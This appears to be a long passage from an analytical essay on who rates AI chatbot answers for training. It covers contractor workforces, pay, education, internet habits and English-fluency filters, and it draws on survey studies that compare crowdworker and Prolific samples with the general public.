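By 2026, a survey of 19 people could no longer describe the workforce. Some OpenAI-related projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document reported in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026).

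One of these efforts became public in September 2026, when *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), on the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to judge ChatGPT's replies to real users. A contractor reads the user's message, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several possible replies. The instructions call for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also train the model not to flatter users or pretend to be human.

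Contractors who review ChatGPT transcripts reportedly earn more than $50 an hour, which Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (2026) calls a high rate for fairly simple work. The Insider's Russian-language account attributes the figure to a single reviewer in North America, so it may not apply to the whole project. The Insider also reports that the contractors work through Mercor, which supplies skilled workers to AI developers, and a recruitment firm called Crossing Hurdles.

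Companies like Mercor recruit qualified people. The Turkish news site Bianet (2026) describes a workforce of programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists, many of whom have lost other work, along with recent advanced-degree graduates who can't find a job. Applicants go through a video interview with an AI avatar, and Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of them. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, found that some reporters with over a decade of experience work for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. An OpenAI project known as Stagecraft has employed about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers from various occupations at $50 an hour or more, according to the Business Insider report quoted in beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, but these freelancers write realistic work tasks for the model instead of comparing its answers.

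Hiring of this kind deliberately makes the pool less like the public. That makes sense for finding mistakes in a contract or a proof, where a representative sample of the public would be of little use, but less sense for judging style. Tom's Hardware reports that contractors on Project Lily flag obvious errors but otherwise do not check facts, and look instead for things such as patronising language, too many emojis and flattery. A lawyer has no special authority on whether an answer sounds patronising, and may well be less likely to notice than someone who left school at 16. Detailed guidelines should reduce the effect of raters' own taste, but one reviewer complained that they keep changing and often contradict each other.

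A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income. Bianet interviewed a communications specialist whose paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks on a project, as the number of workers tripled and tasks disappeared within seconds.

Other raters earn far less by the hour. In 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 over 52 weeks. However, 55% of the workers had at least one other job, so this was not their whole income. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, and 22% said they had been homeless because they could not afford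 housing.

Some of these workers were also highly educated. One, who had a PhD, told the interviewers that the company had advertised for experts in biology but then gave them the same work as everyone else. Another had a master's degree and 15 years in fundraising, and had moved back in with her parents. The combination of education and little money that Pew found on MTurk still exists among people who work for vendors, though the survey can't show how common it is.

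AWU-CWA, a union, and TechEquity tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks. People with a grievance are more likely to see such a post and more likely to respond. The respondents also included content writers and internet safety evaluators, who may never compare two chatbot answers. The survey is good evidence that some data workers in the United States are badly paid, and respondents named 28 different vendors, but it isn't an estimate of what the typical rater earns.

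Findings on health also depend heavily on the sample. In the union's survey, 34% of the workers reported a disability. Moss and colleagues found that about 15% of MTurk workers gave physical or mental health constraints as a reason for working there. They compared this with the 26% of Americans who have a disability and concluded that MTurk does not attract disabled people disproportionately. But the two figures measure different things, because many people with a disability have no trouble holding an ordinary job. Moss and colleagues also note that MTurk workers are younger than the public and that disability becomes more common with age, which further weakens their conclusion.

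A university study, conducted outside both the union and the industry, looked at people who work on several platforms at once. More than half of its participants had a bachelor's degree and nearly two-thirds were men, according to UCLA Anderson Review. It did not aim for a representative sample either. Still, surveys by a polling organisation, a company in the industry and a university have all found that about half or more of the workers have degrees, so the education finding is much firmer than any of the income findings.

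### How often researchers describe their raters

Academic papers could fill some of the gaps that developers have left. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues checked how often they do, using an AI model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main language technology conferences and in one journal. In a test on 41 other papers, the model's labels matched those agreed on by human experts about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two human readers matched each other.

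| Trait of the raters | Tasks that report it, 2018–2021 | Tasks that report it, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Reporting has improved, but there is still no information on the raters' age or gender for more than nine tasks in ten, so readers can't tell whether those raters matched the public even on the traits that quotas usually cover.

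The figures make reporting of education look much more complete than it is, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues instructed the model to count education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts. If the model followed this rule throughout, tasks with expert raters make up 708 of the 894 counted as reporting education in the later period. Only about 16% of tasks with students, crowdworkers and other non-experts included any information on education, up from 4% in the earlier period.

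Academic researchers also moved away from crowdsourcing in the same data, much as developers did. Crowdworkers did 47% of the tasks in the earlier period and 25% in the later one, while the share done by experts rose from 19% to 37%. Academic datasets have therefore probably also become less representative of the public in education.

Researchers more often leave out how they recruited people and what they paid them when those people evaluate a model's output than when they build a dataset. Evaluations, which include studies where people compare chatbots' answers, made up about half of all the tasks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recorded whether papers reported raters' pay but not whether they reported raters' household income, so their audit cannot show how often researchers disclose the latter.

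## What differences remain after demographic matching?

Prolific's standard quotas cover age, sex and ethnicity but not education or income, so a matched sample can still have the education and income gaps that researchers found on MTurk. A developer could add quotas for both. To see what differences would remain, several research teams have asked paid online respondents and a random sample of the public the same questions, then compared people of similar age, education or other traits. The largest remaining differences are in how much people use the internet and how much they know about it, while their opinions match much better.

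Nearly all of these teams worked in the United States, and none asked people to rate AI answers. Their results show traits that quotas miss, but not whether those traits change ratings.

### A quota panel with too many social media users

In *How Well Do My Results Generalize?*, Redmiles, Kross and colleagues compared three groups of Americans on 26 questions about online security and internet use. The benchmark was a late-2015 telephone survey of 3,000 people, reached by random dialling and interviewed in English or Spanish. In January 2017 the team asked the same questions of 480 MTurk workers with a good record and 428 members of an opt-in panel. The panel had quotas for age, race, gender and income, one more trait than Prolific's standard quotas cover.

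| Uses the internet to... | MTurk | Quota panel | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use social media | 97% | 91% | 74% |
| Buy products | 99% | 90% | 78% |
| Apply for a job | 79% | 61% | 50% |
| Look up sensitive health information | 66% | 58% | 50% |
| Apply for government benefits | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Apply for a loan | 22% | 27% | 15% |

The panel's figures were higher than the public's on every measure, although its quotas had worked fairly well. About half of its members were 50 or over, for example, compared with 44% of the population. Redmiles and colleagues split the social media figures by age and found most of the discrepancy among older people.

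| Age | MTurk | Quota panel | Public | Panel minus public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 98% | 96% | 88% | 8 points |
| 30–49 | 97% | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Over 50 | 96% | 87% | 60% | 28 points |

(The MTurk figure for the over-50s may include some younger people. The published percentages fit a group of about 200, but the sample's age breakdown implies only about 106. Since the figure is almost the same at every age, this hardly matters.)

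Nearly all young Americans used social media, so a panel's young members could not differ much from their age group in this respect. Among people over 50, 40% of the public did not use social media, compared with 13% of panel members.

The panel also differed from the public on more of the survey than MTurk did. The differences were significant on 21 of the 26 questions for the panel and on 13 for MTurk, which used no quotas. For example, 15% of panel members said they had lost money in an online scam, twice the figure for either MTurk workers or the public. Careless answering may be part of the explanation, because a few people who tick "yes" at random will inflate the reported rate of a rare event much more than that of a common one. Heavy internet use doesn't explain the difference, since MTurk workers used the internet more for most purposes and reported no more scams than the public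 did.

### Why weighting by age and education did not help

Redmiles and colleagues then weighted the MTurk answers so that three age groups and three education groups had their correct shares. The number of questions with a significant difference fell only from 13 to 11, because three differences stopped being significant and a new one appeared.

| | MTurk, unweighted | MTurk, weighted | Public |
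|---|---|---|---|
| Uses social media | 97% | 96% | 74% |
| Applies for jobs online | 79% | 74% | 50% |
| Gets security advice from websites | 58% | 52% | 21% |

The age table above shows why weighting failed to correct the figure for social media use. The three MTurk age groups are at 98%, 97% and 96%, so no age weighting can bring their average below 96%. Only about 16 of the 480 workers did not use social media, and a researcher would have to count each of them many times over to reach the public's 74%.

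Weighting by education could not reduce the error much either. In the telephone survey, 74% of people with a bachelor's degree used social media, and so did 74% of people without one. MTurk had too many graduates, but that caused no error on this question. The error came from selection within cells, which the bias formula expresses as a covariance between taking part and the answer.

Redmiles and colleagues suspected that MTurk workers differ from the public mainly in internet skill and online activity, but they had not measured skill. Their comparison also has two weaknesses. The public answered by telephone and the other respondents answered online, where people may be franker about sensitive matters. The telephone survey was more than a year older, and some people may have started using social media in the meantime. That could explain a few points of the 28-point gap among people over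 50, but hardly all of it.

### Internet skill, Reddit and generosity

A comparison from the summer of 2016 avoids both problems. In *Do the Online Activities of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Mirror Those of the General Population?*, Shaw and Hargittai (2021) asked the same questions of 1,204 MTurk workers and 1,512 members of a panel that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, maintains to represent American adults. Both groups answered online within the same six weeks.

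| | MTurk | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week visiting websites | 24.0 | 14.7 |
| Internet skill (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Uses Facebook | 84% | 80% |
| Uses Instagram | 54% | 34% |
| Uses Twitter | 65% | 27% |
| Uses Reddit | 73% | 12% |
| Has asked or answered a question in an online forum | 64% | 47% |
| Has added a code to a coupon site | 36% | 36% |

Shaw and Hargittai measured skill by asking people how well they understood six terms, including "cache", "spyware" and "phishing", and averaging their answers. The difference of 0.6 is a little over half a standard deviation in the national sample. Because people rated themselves, some of the difference may reflect confidence rather than skill. Neither group included people who are never online, so the gap between MTurk workers and the whole public was probably wider.

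Shaw and Hargittai then used a regression to compare people who were alike in age, gender, education, income, race, employment, rural residence, internet skill, hours online and number of places with internet access. The gap on Instagram disappeared. MTurk workers were now slightly less likely to use Facebook and Snapchat than similar people in the national sample, although the Facebook result was not quite significant. But their odds of using Twitter were still about three times as high, and their odds of using Reddit about 11 times as high, which would raise a 12% chance of using Reddit to about 60%.

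The workers were therefore keener on only some online activities. They were much more likely to use Reddit, and they also remained more likely to ask or answer questions in forums and on question-and-answer sites after the controls. Shaw and Hargittai had no theory that predicted which sites would stand out, and they warn against inventing explanations for individual sites after the fact. Still, Reddit users read strangers' written answers and vote them up or down, much as raters do. A pool with so many Reddit users may have picked up a particular idea of what a good answer looks like, and quotas on age, sex, ethnicity, education or income would not change that.

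Hargittai and Shaw had already reported the difference in skill in *Comparing Internet Experiences and Prosociality in Amazon Mechanical Turk and Population-Based Survey Samples* (2020), which also compared the groups on prosociality, broadly a person's willingness to help others. Prosociality is harder to measure among crowdworkers than it looks. In *Turkers of the World Unite*, Almaatouq, Krafft and colleagues (2020) gave 2,337 crowdworkers money that they could share with another MTurk worker, a worker from a different platform or a randomly chosen stranger. They favoured other crowdworkers, especially fellow MTurk workers. If participants in an ordinary sharing game on MTurk assume that their partner works there too, their generosity may be partly loyalty to colleagues, and a researcher could mistake it for kindness to people in general.

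### A Prolific sample matched on age, sex and ethnicity

MTurk has closed, and Prolific's members could differ from MTurk's. The best test so far is by Tang and colleagues. In February 2022 they bought a Prolific "representative sample" of 800 Americans, matched on age, sex and ethnicity. They asked 30 questions about privacy and security that Pew had asked 4,272 members of its randomly recruited panel in June 2019.

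The matched sample had the right proportions of men and women and came close on race, but its education was far off.

| | Matched Prolific sample | Pew, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 13% | 38% |
| Some college | 34% | 31% |
| College graduate | 53% | 30% |

Although the sample was matched on age, only 12% of it was aged 65 or over, compared with 20% of Pew's sample. This is probably because the top age bracket is broad. It starts at 55 in Prolific's current version, so people in their late fifties can fill places that would otherwise go to people in their eighties.

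To compare the answers, Tang and colleagues used the total variation distance. For each possible answer, take the difference between the shares of the two samples that gave it, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the sum:

distance = ½ × Σ_i |P_i − Q_i|

Here P_i is the share of one sample that chose answer i, and Q_i is the share of the other. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. It equals the smallest share of one sample that would have to change answers for the distributions to match. On a yes-or-no question, it is the gap between the two samples' percentages for "yes".

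One question asked what it means if a website uses cookies. (The site can track your visits and activity.)

| | Matched Prolific sample | Pew | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.7% | 62.6% | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | 3.8% | 9.3% | 5.5 |
| Not sure | 6.5% | 28.2% | 21.7 |

The differences add up to 54.3 points. Half of that is 27.1, a distance of about .27, which means that more than a quarter of the Prolific sample would have to answer differently to match the public.

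Tang's team also recruited 800 other people on Prolific, with equal numbers of men and women but no other quotas. Comparing the two samples shows how much difference the extra quotas made.

| Type of question | Questions | Matched on age, sex and ethnicity | Balanced on gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 5 | .22 | .27 |
| Knowledge | 8 | .23 | .24 |
| Experience | 5 | .07 | .06 |
| Perceptions | 8 | .05 | .05 |
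| Beliefs | 4 | .07 | .08 |
| All | 30 | .13 | .14 |

In the gender-balanced sample, 45% of people were under 30, only 2% were 65 or over and 4% were Black. Correcting most of these imbalances reduced the average distance from the public by only .01. The matched sample cost $2,784 and took 49 hours to fill, compared with $1,600 and two and a half hours for the gender-balanced sample. The quotas helped somewhat on behaviour, where the gender-balanced sample had far too many young social media users, but most of that gap remained.

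Four of the five behaviour questions were about social media. In the matched sample, 59% used Twitter and 64% used Instagram, compared with 23% and 38% of Pew's panel. The fifth question asked whether people had recently decided against a product because of privacy worries, and the two samples were almost identical, at 52% each. The average of .22 is therefore weak evidence about behaviour in general. Tang and colleagues also suggest that some participants may claim to use a site because they fear that saying no would exclude them from a study and its pay.

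The knowledge gap partly reflects a difference in confidence. When asked who cannot see what a person does in a browser's private mode, 37% of the Prolific sample answered correctly, compared with 24% of the public in Pew's sample. More of the Prolific sample also answered incorrectly (39% compared with 26%), because only 24% chose "not sure", half the share in Pew's sample. Raters who are reluctant to say "I don't know" could be a problem for a developer, particularly when an AI answer is fluent but wrong.

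The matched sample's answers about perceptions and beliefs were close to the public's. For example, 47% of Prolific participants said they were very or somewhat confident that companies would follow their own privacy policies, compared with 42% of the public. The average distance was .05, which is small given that two random samples of these sizes would differ by about .02 on such a question by chance. Exceptions included a right to remove negative media coverage of oneself from search results, which 44% of the Prolific sample and 56% of the public supported.

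This is good evidence for matched Prolific samples, at least for opinions about privacy. Rating an AI answer draws on opinion, such as whether the answer is too long, but also on knowledge. A rater may need to know some tenancy law to notice that an answer about a deposit gives the wrong deadline.

### Older and less educated participants were the least typical

The knowledge gap remained when people with the same education were compared, so the lack of education quotas does not fully explain it. The average distance was smaller among graduates, at .13, but it was .27 among people with no more than a high school education. It was also larger for people over 50 (.28) than for those under 30 (.15). The high school figure is less certain because the matched sample included only about 100 people in that group, but chance would produce a distance of roughly .05 in a group of that size.

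The people Prolific has most trouble recruiting are thus also the least like their peers. We would expect this if comfort with computers affects who joins. Many young graduates are comfortable with computers, so those on Prolific are fairly ordinary. A 70-year-old who left school at 18 and now answers online questionnaires for pay is probably unusual for that age and education. Giving more places to such groups makes the sample look more like the census, but many of the added people will be atypical of their group.

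Tang and colleagues also weighted by age, sex, education and race, while keeping only people who had passed an attention check and were either under 50 or had some college education. The average distance fell from .23 to .17 on knowledge and from .22 to .19 on behaviour. Education therefore probably accounts for some of the gap in knowledge, but most of that gap remained.

Both surveys took place online, so they avoid the difference between telephone and web that complicates the earlier study. The dates are a bigger concern, because the surveys were more than two and a half years apart, with a pandemic in between. Tang and colleagues could check for changes in social media use with a newer Pew survey. Between 2019 and 2021, Facebook use went from 71% to 69%, Instagram use went from 38% to 40%, and Twitter use stayed at 23%. The knowledge questions have no such check. The public may have learned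 some of the answers by 2022, such as that Facebook owned both WhatsApp and Instagram, which 67% of the Prolific sample knew, compared with only 29% of Pew's panel.

The team ran the same survey on MTurk. In the unfiltered data, 48% of respondents said that someone had tried to take out credit in their name during the past year, compared with 6% of the public. When asked to define "digital privacy" in their own words, 39% gave a nonsensical, irrelevant or copied answer. Differences like these have more to do with bots and careless workers than with the tastes of the people who sign up. On Prolific, fewer than 1% gave such answers, so its participants' high knowledge scores are probably not due to careless answering.

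### Experience with AI

Prior use of AI is a trait closer to the rating task. In late 2023, 84% of participants in PRISM, the preference dataset collected through Prolific, had used language models directly or indirectly. In Pew surveys of American adults, 18% said in July 2023 that they had ever used ChatGPT, and 23% said so in February 2024.

The gap of about 60 points should not be taken literally, because the two questions differ. PRISM's question covered every language model, and "indirect" use could include a model built into another product, such as a search engine. Pew asked only about ChatGPT, and some people who had never used it may have used a competitor. PRISM also included people from many countries, while Pew's figures are for the United States. Still, the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, given how much more Prolific's members know about and use other technology.

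By early 2025, 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, according to Pew. As more of the public tries chatbots, raters will differ less and less from other people in whether they have ever used one, though they may still differ in how often they do. Raters also gain experience from the work itself, so even if a developer reserved some places for people who had never used a chatbot, they would no longer fit that description after their first task.

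### Political and religious differences, and what controls can remove

There is also evidence that most differences between crowdworkers and the public come from traits that researchers can measure. For *The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples*, Levay, Freese and Druckman surveyed about 2,000 MTurk workers in June 2013, using questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. They compared the answers with those of 3,860 people, recruited at random by a polling company, who had taken the 2012 edition online.

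The workers were on average 16 years younger than the public and much more liberal. Levay and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much of each difference would remain between otherwise similar people. For personal characteristics such as churchgoing, they controlled for age, gender, race, income and education. For political attitudes, they also controlled for marital status, being an atheist or agnostic, political ideology and party.

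| | MTurk | Public | Gap | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would let gay and lesbian couples adopt | 82% | 62% | 21 points | 3 points |
| Supports the death penalty | 54% | 75% | −20 points | −9 points |
| Days a week getting news online | 4.9 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Attends religious services | 29% | 55% | −26 points | −22 points |
| Owns a home | 38% | 72% | −34 points | −20 points |

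Most political gaps shrank a great deal, as in the first row. Of 39 political items, 25 still differed significantly, but usually by small amounts. Levay and colleagues conclude that MTurk workers do not seem to differ from the public in fundamental ways that can't be measured, and that their data can be useful to researchers who measure enough traits.

That conclusion is fair for a researcher who has asked about religion and party, but it applies less to demographic quotas. Ideology and party are themselves political opinions, so they unsurprisingly account for much of the difference in other political opinions. With demographic controls alone, the gap in attendance at religious services barely changed. The gap in online news barely changed even with the full set of controls, which fits what Redmiles's team and Shaw and Hargittai found about internet use. Prolific sells a version of its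 sample that matches party affiliation, and Levay's results suggest that this would help with political questions, but no version has a quota for religion or internet use.

Health differences also remain after demographic adjustment. Walters, Christakis and Wright (2018), in *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors*, compared 984 MTurk workers with two national health surveys, adjusting for sex, race, education, income and employment. On a two-question test for depression, workers under 30 were 2.4 times as likely as the public to screen positive, and those in their thirties and forties were more than three times as likely, but those aged 50 and over were about 40% less likely. MTurk workers of all ages were less likely to have had a flu vaccination and less likely to smoke. People may admit to low mood more readily on a website than to an interviewer,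 which could explain some of the higher rate among younger workers but not the lower rate among older ones.

A single correction for "the kind of person who works online" would therefore fail, because for depression it would have to lower the figure for workers in their forties and raise it for those in their fifties. Depression might affect how workers rate answers to a user in distress, though Walters and colleagues did not study that.

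### Why similar effects need not mean similar levels

Social scientists often defend the use of crowdworkers by pointing out that experiments give much the same results with them as with the public. In *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015) tested this with 20 experiments on subjects ranging from mortgage foreclosures to the interrogation of terrorism suspects. Each had already run on a randomly recruited national sample, and the team repeated it on MTurk with the same wording. Participants saw one of several versions of a text, chosen at random, and then answered a question. The treatment effect is the difference in average answers between two groups that saw different versions.

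Of 36 treatment effects, 29 were either significant in the same direction in both samples or significant in neither. The other seven were significant in only one sample. Effect sizes were usually similar, though in four of the 20 experiments the first effect the team compared was significantly larger or smaller on MTurk. Weighting the workers to match the population removed two of the seven disagreements but made the differences between the samples larger in two other experiments.

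This is strong evidence for using crowdworkers in experiments of this kind. But a sample can give the right effect while its averages are wrong. Let μ₀ be the public's average answer without the treatment and μ₁ its average with it. If the sample's average is too high by the same amount b in both groups, the error cancels:

(μ₁ + b) − (μ₀ + b) = μ₁ − μ₀

In the earlier example of women over 55, heavy internet users made up half of the cell but 90% of its raters. The long answer B appealed to 30% of heavy users and 60% of light users. Suppose the developer rewrites answer B in plainer language, and it then appeals to another 10% of each group.

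| | Prefer B before | Prefer B after | Effect of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women in the cell | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Raters from the cell | 33% | 43% | 10 points |

The raters estimate the rewrite's effect exactly, but most of them still prefer answer A, while most women in the cell now prefer answer B.

The error cancels only if the treatment affects the missing people as much as those who took part. If plainer language helped light users more than heavy users, the effect measured among the raters would also be too small. An extreme starting level can hide an effect too. Mullinix and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which people become more willing to let a hate group hold a rally after reading about free speech. The effect appeared in the national sample and on MTurk, but not among voters leaving polling stations. Those voters were already very tolerant of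 the rally even without reading about free speech, perhaps because they had just exercised their own rights, so reading about it had little room to change their minds.

The results from Mullinix's team are encouraging for developers who want to measure an effect, such as whether a rewrite made an answer more popular. But a reward model is trained on the share of raters who chose each answer. That share is a level of preference rather than a change in it, so any difference in taste between raters and the public directly affects the model's scores.

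## What does recruiting in English do to the pool?

Raters have to understand an English answer to judge it, so developers who want ratings of English answers recruit people who say they are fluent. This changes who can fill a quota. Researchers often ask for much more than fluency.

### From fluent readers to native speakers

In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) asked 210 people on Prolific to read social media posts about politicians and social groups, and to score how trustworthy, sociable and competent each writer seemed to find the politician or group. The main text describes the raters as fluent English speakers based in English-speaking countries, but the filters listed in the appendix were much stricter. The last column below gives invented examples of people who read English well but would still be ineligible.

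| Filter | Setting | Fluent reader it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Country of residence | Nine mainly English-speaking countries | A teacher in Mumbai |
| Country of birth | The same nine | A nurse in Chicago who was born in Manila |
| First language | English | A Texan whose parents spoke only Spanish |
| Primary language | English | A civil servant in Montreal who works in French |
| Fluent languages | English | Nobody |
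| Education | Usually at least a technical or community college degree | A bookkeeper who left school at 18 |
| Track record | 99% approval and over 500 approved submissions, later 2,000 | Anyone new to the site |

The nine countries include Belize and Barbados but not India, Nigeria or Jamaica. Prolific shows researchers how many people remain eligible after each filter. Ayesh and colleagues report that this number fell every time, but they don't say by how much.

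They had some reason to be strict, because the posts were full of sarcasm about American politics. But people with such similar language backgrounds still disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence.

A developer could use the same filters to recruit raters for chatbot answers, but not with Prolific's census-matched samples, which require fluency and allow almost no further screening. A team that requires native speakers therefore has to give up the ready-made quotas.

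Workers on Prolific declare their own languages. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people judge whether one statement follows from another, calls self-reported proficiency a generally appropriate approximation. Most of its 21 raters were not native speakers, and on average they scored their own reading at 5.7 out of 6. But many of them were master's students, who have probably had their English tested often and have less reason to exaggerate than people who need the work.

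Some teams therefore test people, and the test can select for more than fluency. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, needed raters to judge how certain an AI answer sounded in each of five languages. For each language, they tested 15 people who reported one of the top two levels on the six-level European proficiency scale. They kept the six whose ratings were closest to the researchers' own, then chose three of those by how long they had taken. Most of the people they rejected may have been fluent but heard "most likely" as slightly more or less certain than the researchers did.

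Vendors can also test speech. Mercor's video interview with an AI avatar, for example, presumably favours confident speakers, although a rater may never need to speak.

### Who fills a Latino or Asian quota

Between 2017 and 2021, 22% of people in the United States aged five and over spoke a language other than English at home, and 62% of them spoke English "very well" (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025). The other 38% make up about 8% of that age group (0.22 × 0.38).

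Recruiting in English loses 8% of the public, and Latino and Asian Americans are much more likely to be among them. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *English proficiency of Hispanic population in the U.S., 2021* and Im (2025), in *Facts about Asians in the U.S.*, both based on census data.

| Speak only English at home, or speak it "very well" | Latinos | Asians |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 70% |
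| Born in the US, aged 5 and over | 91% | 95% |
| Born abroad, aged 5 and over | 38% | 59% |

Suppose a developer reserves 100 places for Latino adults and 100 for Asian adults. (Prolific's standard version has no Latino quota, so the developer would have to add one.) In a random sample, about 33 of the Latinos and 30 of the Asians would speak English less than very well. If only fluent speakers can join, fluent Latinos and Asians will take those places, and both quotas will still fill.

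The replacements are more likely to have been born in the United States. Pew's percentages imply that immigrants make up about 36% of Latinos aged five and over, but only 19% of those who speak English very well (0.36 × 38% / 72%, since 38% of Latino immigrants and 72% of all Latinos of that age speak English very well). Among Asians, the immigrant share falls from 58% to 47%. The quota produces the right number of Latinos but includes only about half as many Latino immigrants as it should.

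Requiring English as a first language would exclude many more people. Pew Research Center's *Key facts about U.S. Latinos* (2022, since updated with 2024 census data) reports that 71% of Latinos speak English proficiently but 68% speak Spanish at home. Im reports that only 37% of Asians speak English at home. People don't always speak their first language at home, but such a filter could plausibly exclude half or more of each group.

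Suppose that 50% of fluent English speakers and 80% of everyone else prefer the shorter of two answers. The true figure for Latino adults is then 0.67 × 50% + 0.33 × 80% = 60%, but only 50% of the Latino raters, who are all fluent, prefer the shorter answer. For the whole country, where only 8% of adults are missing from the pool, the error is 2.4 points. A developer who wants a national average could accept that, but one who reports results for each ethnic group would be misled. Weighting can't correct the error, just as it can't correct for people who are never online.

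These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat, because the census question is about speaking. People who speak English "well" but not "very well" may read it comfortably and call themselves fluent on Prolific. The gap is also shrinking, as the share of Latinos who speak English proficiently rose from 59% in 2000 to 71% in 2024.

Ratings of English answers need to represent people who struggle with English, because some of them write to chatbots in imperfect English. A model may answer a clumsily worded question differently. Raters in many projects write their own prompts, and if all of them are fluent, they may rarely see the answers that less fluent users receive. Other people who struggle with English use chatbots in their own language, and a developer who wants to serve them needs ratings in languages such as Spanish or Vietnamese.

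### Countries where people learn English at school

In India, Nigeria and Kenya, English is a language of government and higher education, but relatively few people grow up speaking it at home. Most English speakers there learn it at school, and those who stay in school longer tend to know it better. Cities also have more English-language schools and more office jobs that require English. If a study fills its quota of Indian women over 55 only with fluent English readers, it will therefore recruit mostly educated women from cities.

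India's 2011 census counted about 129 million people who spoke English as a first, second or third language, or roughly one Indian in ten. Many would not have been fluent enough to compare two long chatbot answers. A developer recruiting in English could therefore match India's age, sex and regional shares exactly and still draw all its raters from less than a tenth of the population.

This may also help explain why so many of OpenAI's early raters had degrees. Of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey, 22% were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi. The company's screening tests favoured people who could read English closely, and in both countries many of those people have been to university.

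### German and Chinese speakers on Prolific

*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) gives some idea of how the pool differs between languages. The researchers tested how seven models respond to false claims from users in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. They then showed some of the responses to 300 people on Prolific, 100 native speakers each of English, German and Chinese. They left out Hindi and Yoruba speakers because the models did not consistently write natural-sounding responses in those languages.

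The Chinese speakers were the most educated on average, followed by the German speakers and then the English speakers. We would expect this if requiring English selects for more educated people. The task instructions were in English for everyone, so the German and Chinese speakers had to know a second language to take part.

But there are other possible reasons. The English speakers all had to live in the United States, while the other two groups could live anywhere. Some of the Chinese speakers may have been students or professionals abroad. School systems also differ, so a German with a good vocational qualification may not fit neatly into American categories such as "some college".

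The researchers tried to balance the three groups by education but found too few Chinese speakers on Prolific to do so on a larger scale. Quotas for several traits at once would have been even harder to fill. Rathi and colleagues had earlier found that bots made up an unusually large share of their Mandarin submissions because the pool was small, so they asked people to write out a sentence in Chinese characters by hand. The 2026 study also asked for a handwritten sentence, a line from a Tang dynasty poem, and removed one person whose handwriting was AI-generated.

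The three groups also reacted differently to the chatbot's responses. Participants rated the accuracy of a false statement, read a response to it, and then rated the statement again. Among English and German speakers, only responses that plainly called the statement wrong reliably lowered the ratings. Among Chinese speakers, the only significant change came from responses that first praised or agreed with the statement and then hinted at a problem.

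Chinese speakers may be better at picking up indirect criticism, but the difference could easily come from the topics or from chance. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations. Each language had its own five statements and responses, the Chinese speakers had more education, and there were only about 25 people for each type of response in each language.

### What fluency could change in a rating

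We can guess at several effects. In the landlord and deposit example, a less fluent reader might prefer the four-sentence answer because a full page is tiring, or the full page because its headings make it easier to follow. An idiom such as "don't let them fob you off" might seem friendly to one rater and mean nothing to another. A rater who learned English from textbooks may miss a patronising tone or an unfamiliar slur, or mistake ordinary dialect for bad grammar.

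To test these guesses, researchers would need to give the same English answers to native and non-native raters with similar education. The studies below each make a slightly different comparison.

*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) had two people from each of several countries rate AI-written stories in their own language and in English. The two Indonesians' scores for stories in Indonesian correlated at 0.9 for cultural relevance, 0.8 for fluency and 0.7 for coherence. For stories in English, their correlations fell as low as 0.2, and the two Egyptians' fluency scores had a correlation of zero. The two Chinese raters still agreed fairly well on stories in English, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9.

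The researchers suggest that one rater may have preferred concise English and the other richer description, but they did not test this. With only two people per country, the result may reflect those individuals. A correlation can also drop sharply when nearly every story gets the same high score, because a few stray scores then account for most of the variation. The study had no native English speakers for comparison.

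If fluency does affect ratings, it matters whether it adds noise or bias. Suppose raters who understood everything would prefer the short answer 70 to 30, but a quarter of the ratings are effectively random because the raters didn't follow what they read. The split becomes 65 to 35, and the gap a reward model learns between the two answers' scores falls from 0.85 to 0.62. The short answer still scores higher, and more ratings would help the developer measure the smaller gap precisely. But if less fluent raters consistently prefer a different style, leaving them out could change which answer scores higher.

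Rathi and colleagues found a consistent difference, but it relates to the language of the answer, not the rater's fluency. On Prolific, they recruited bilingual people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language. They showed participants hard geography questions with the start of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...", and participants chose whether to rely on that answer or look it up. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language.

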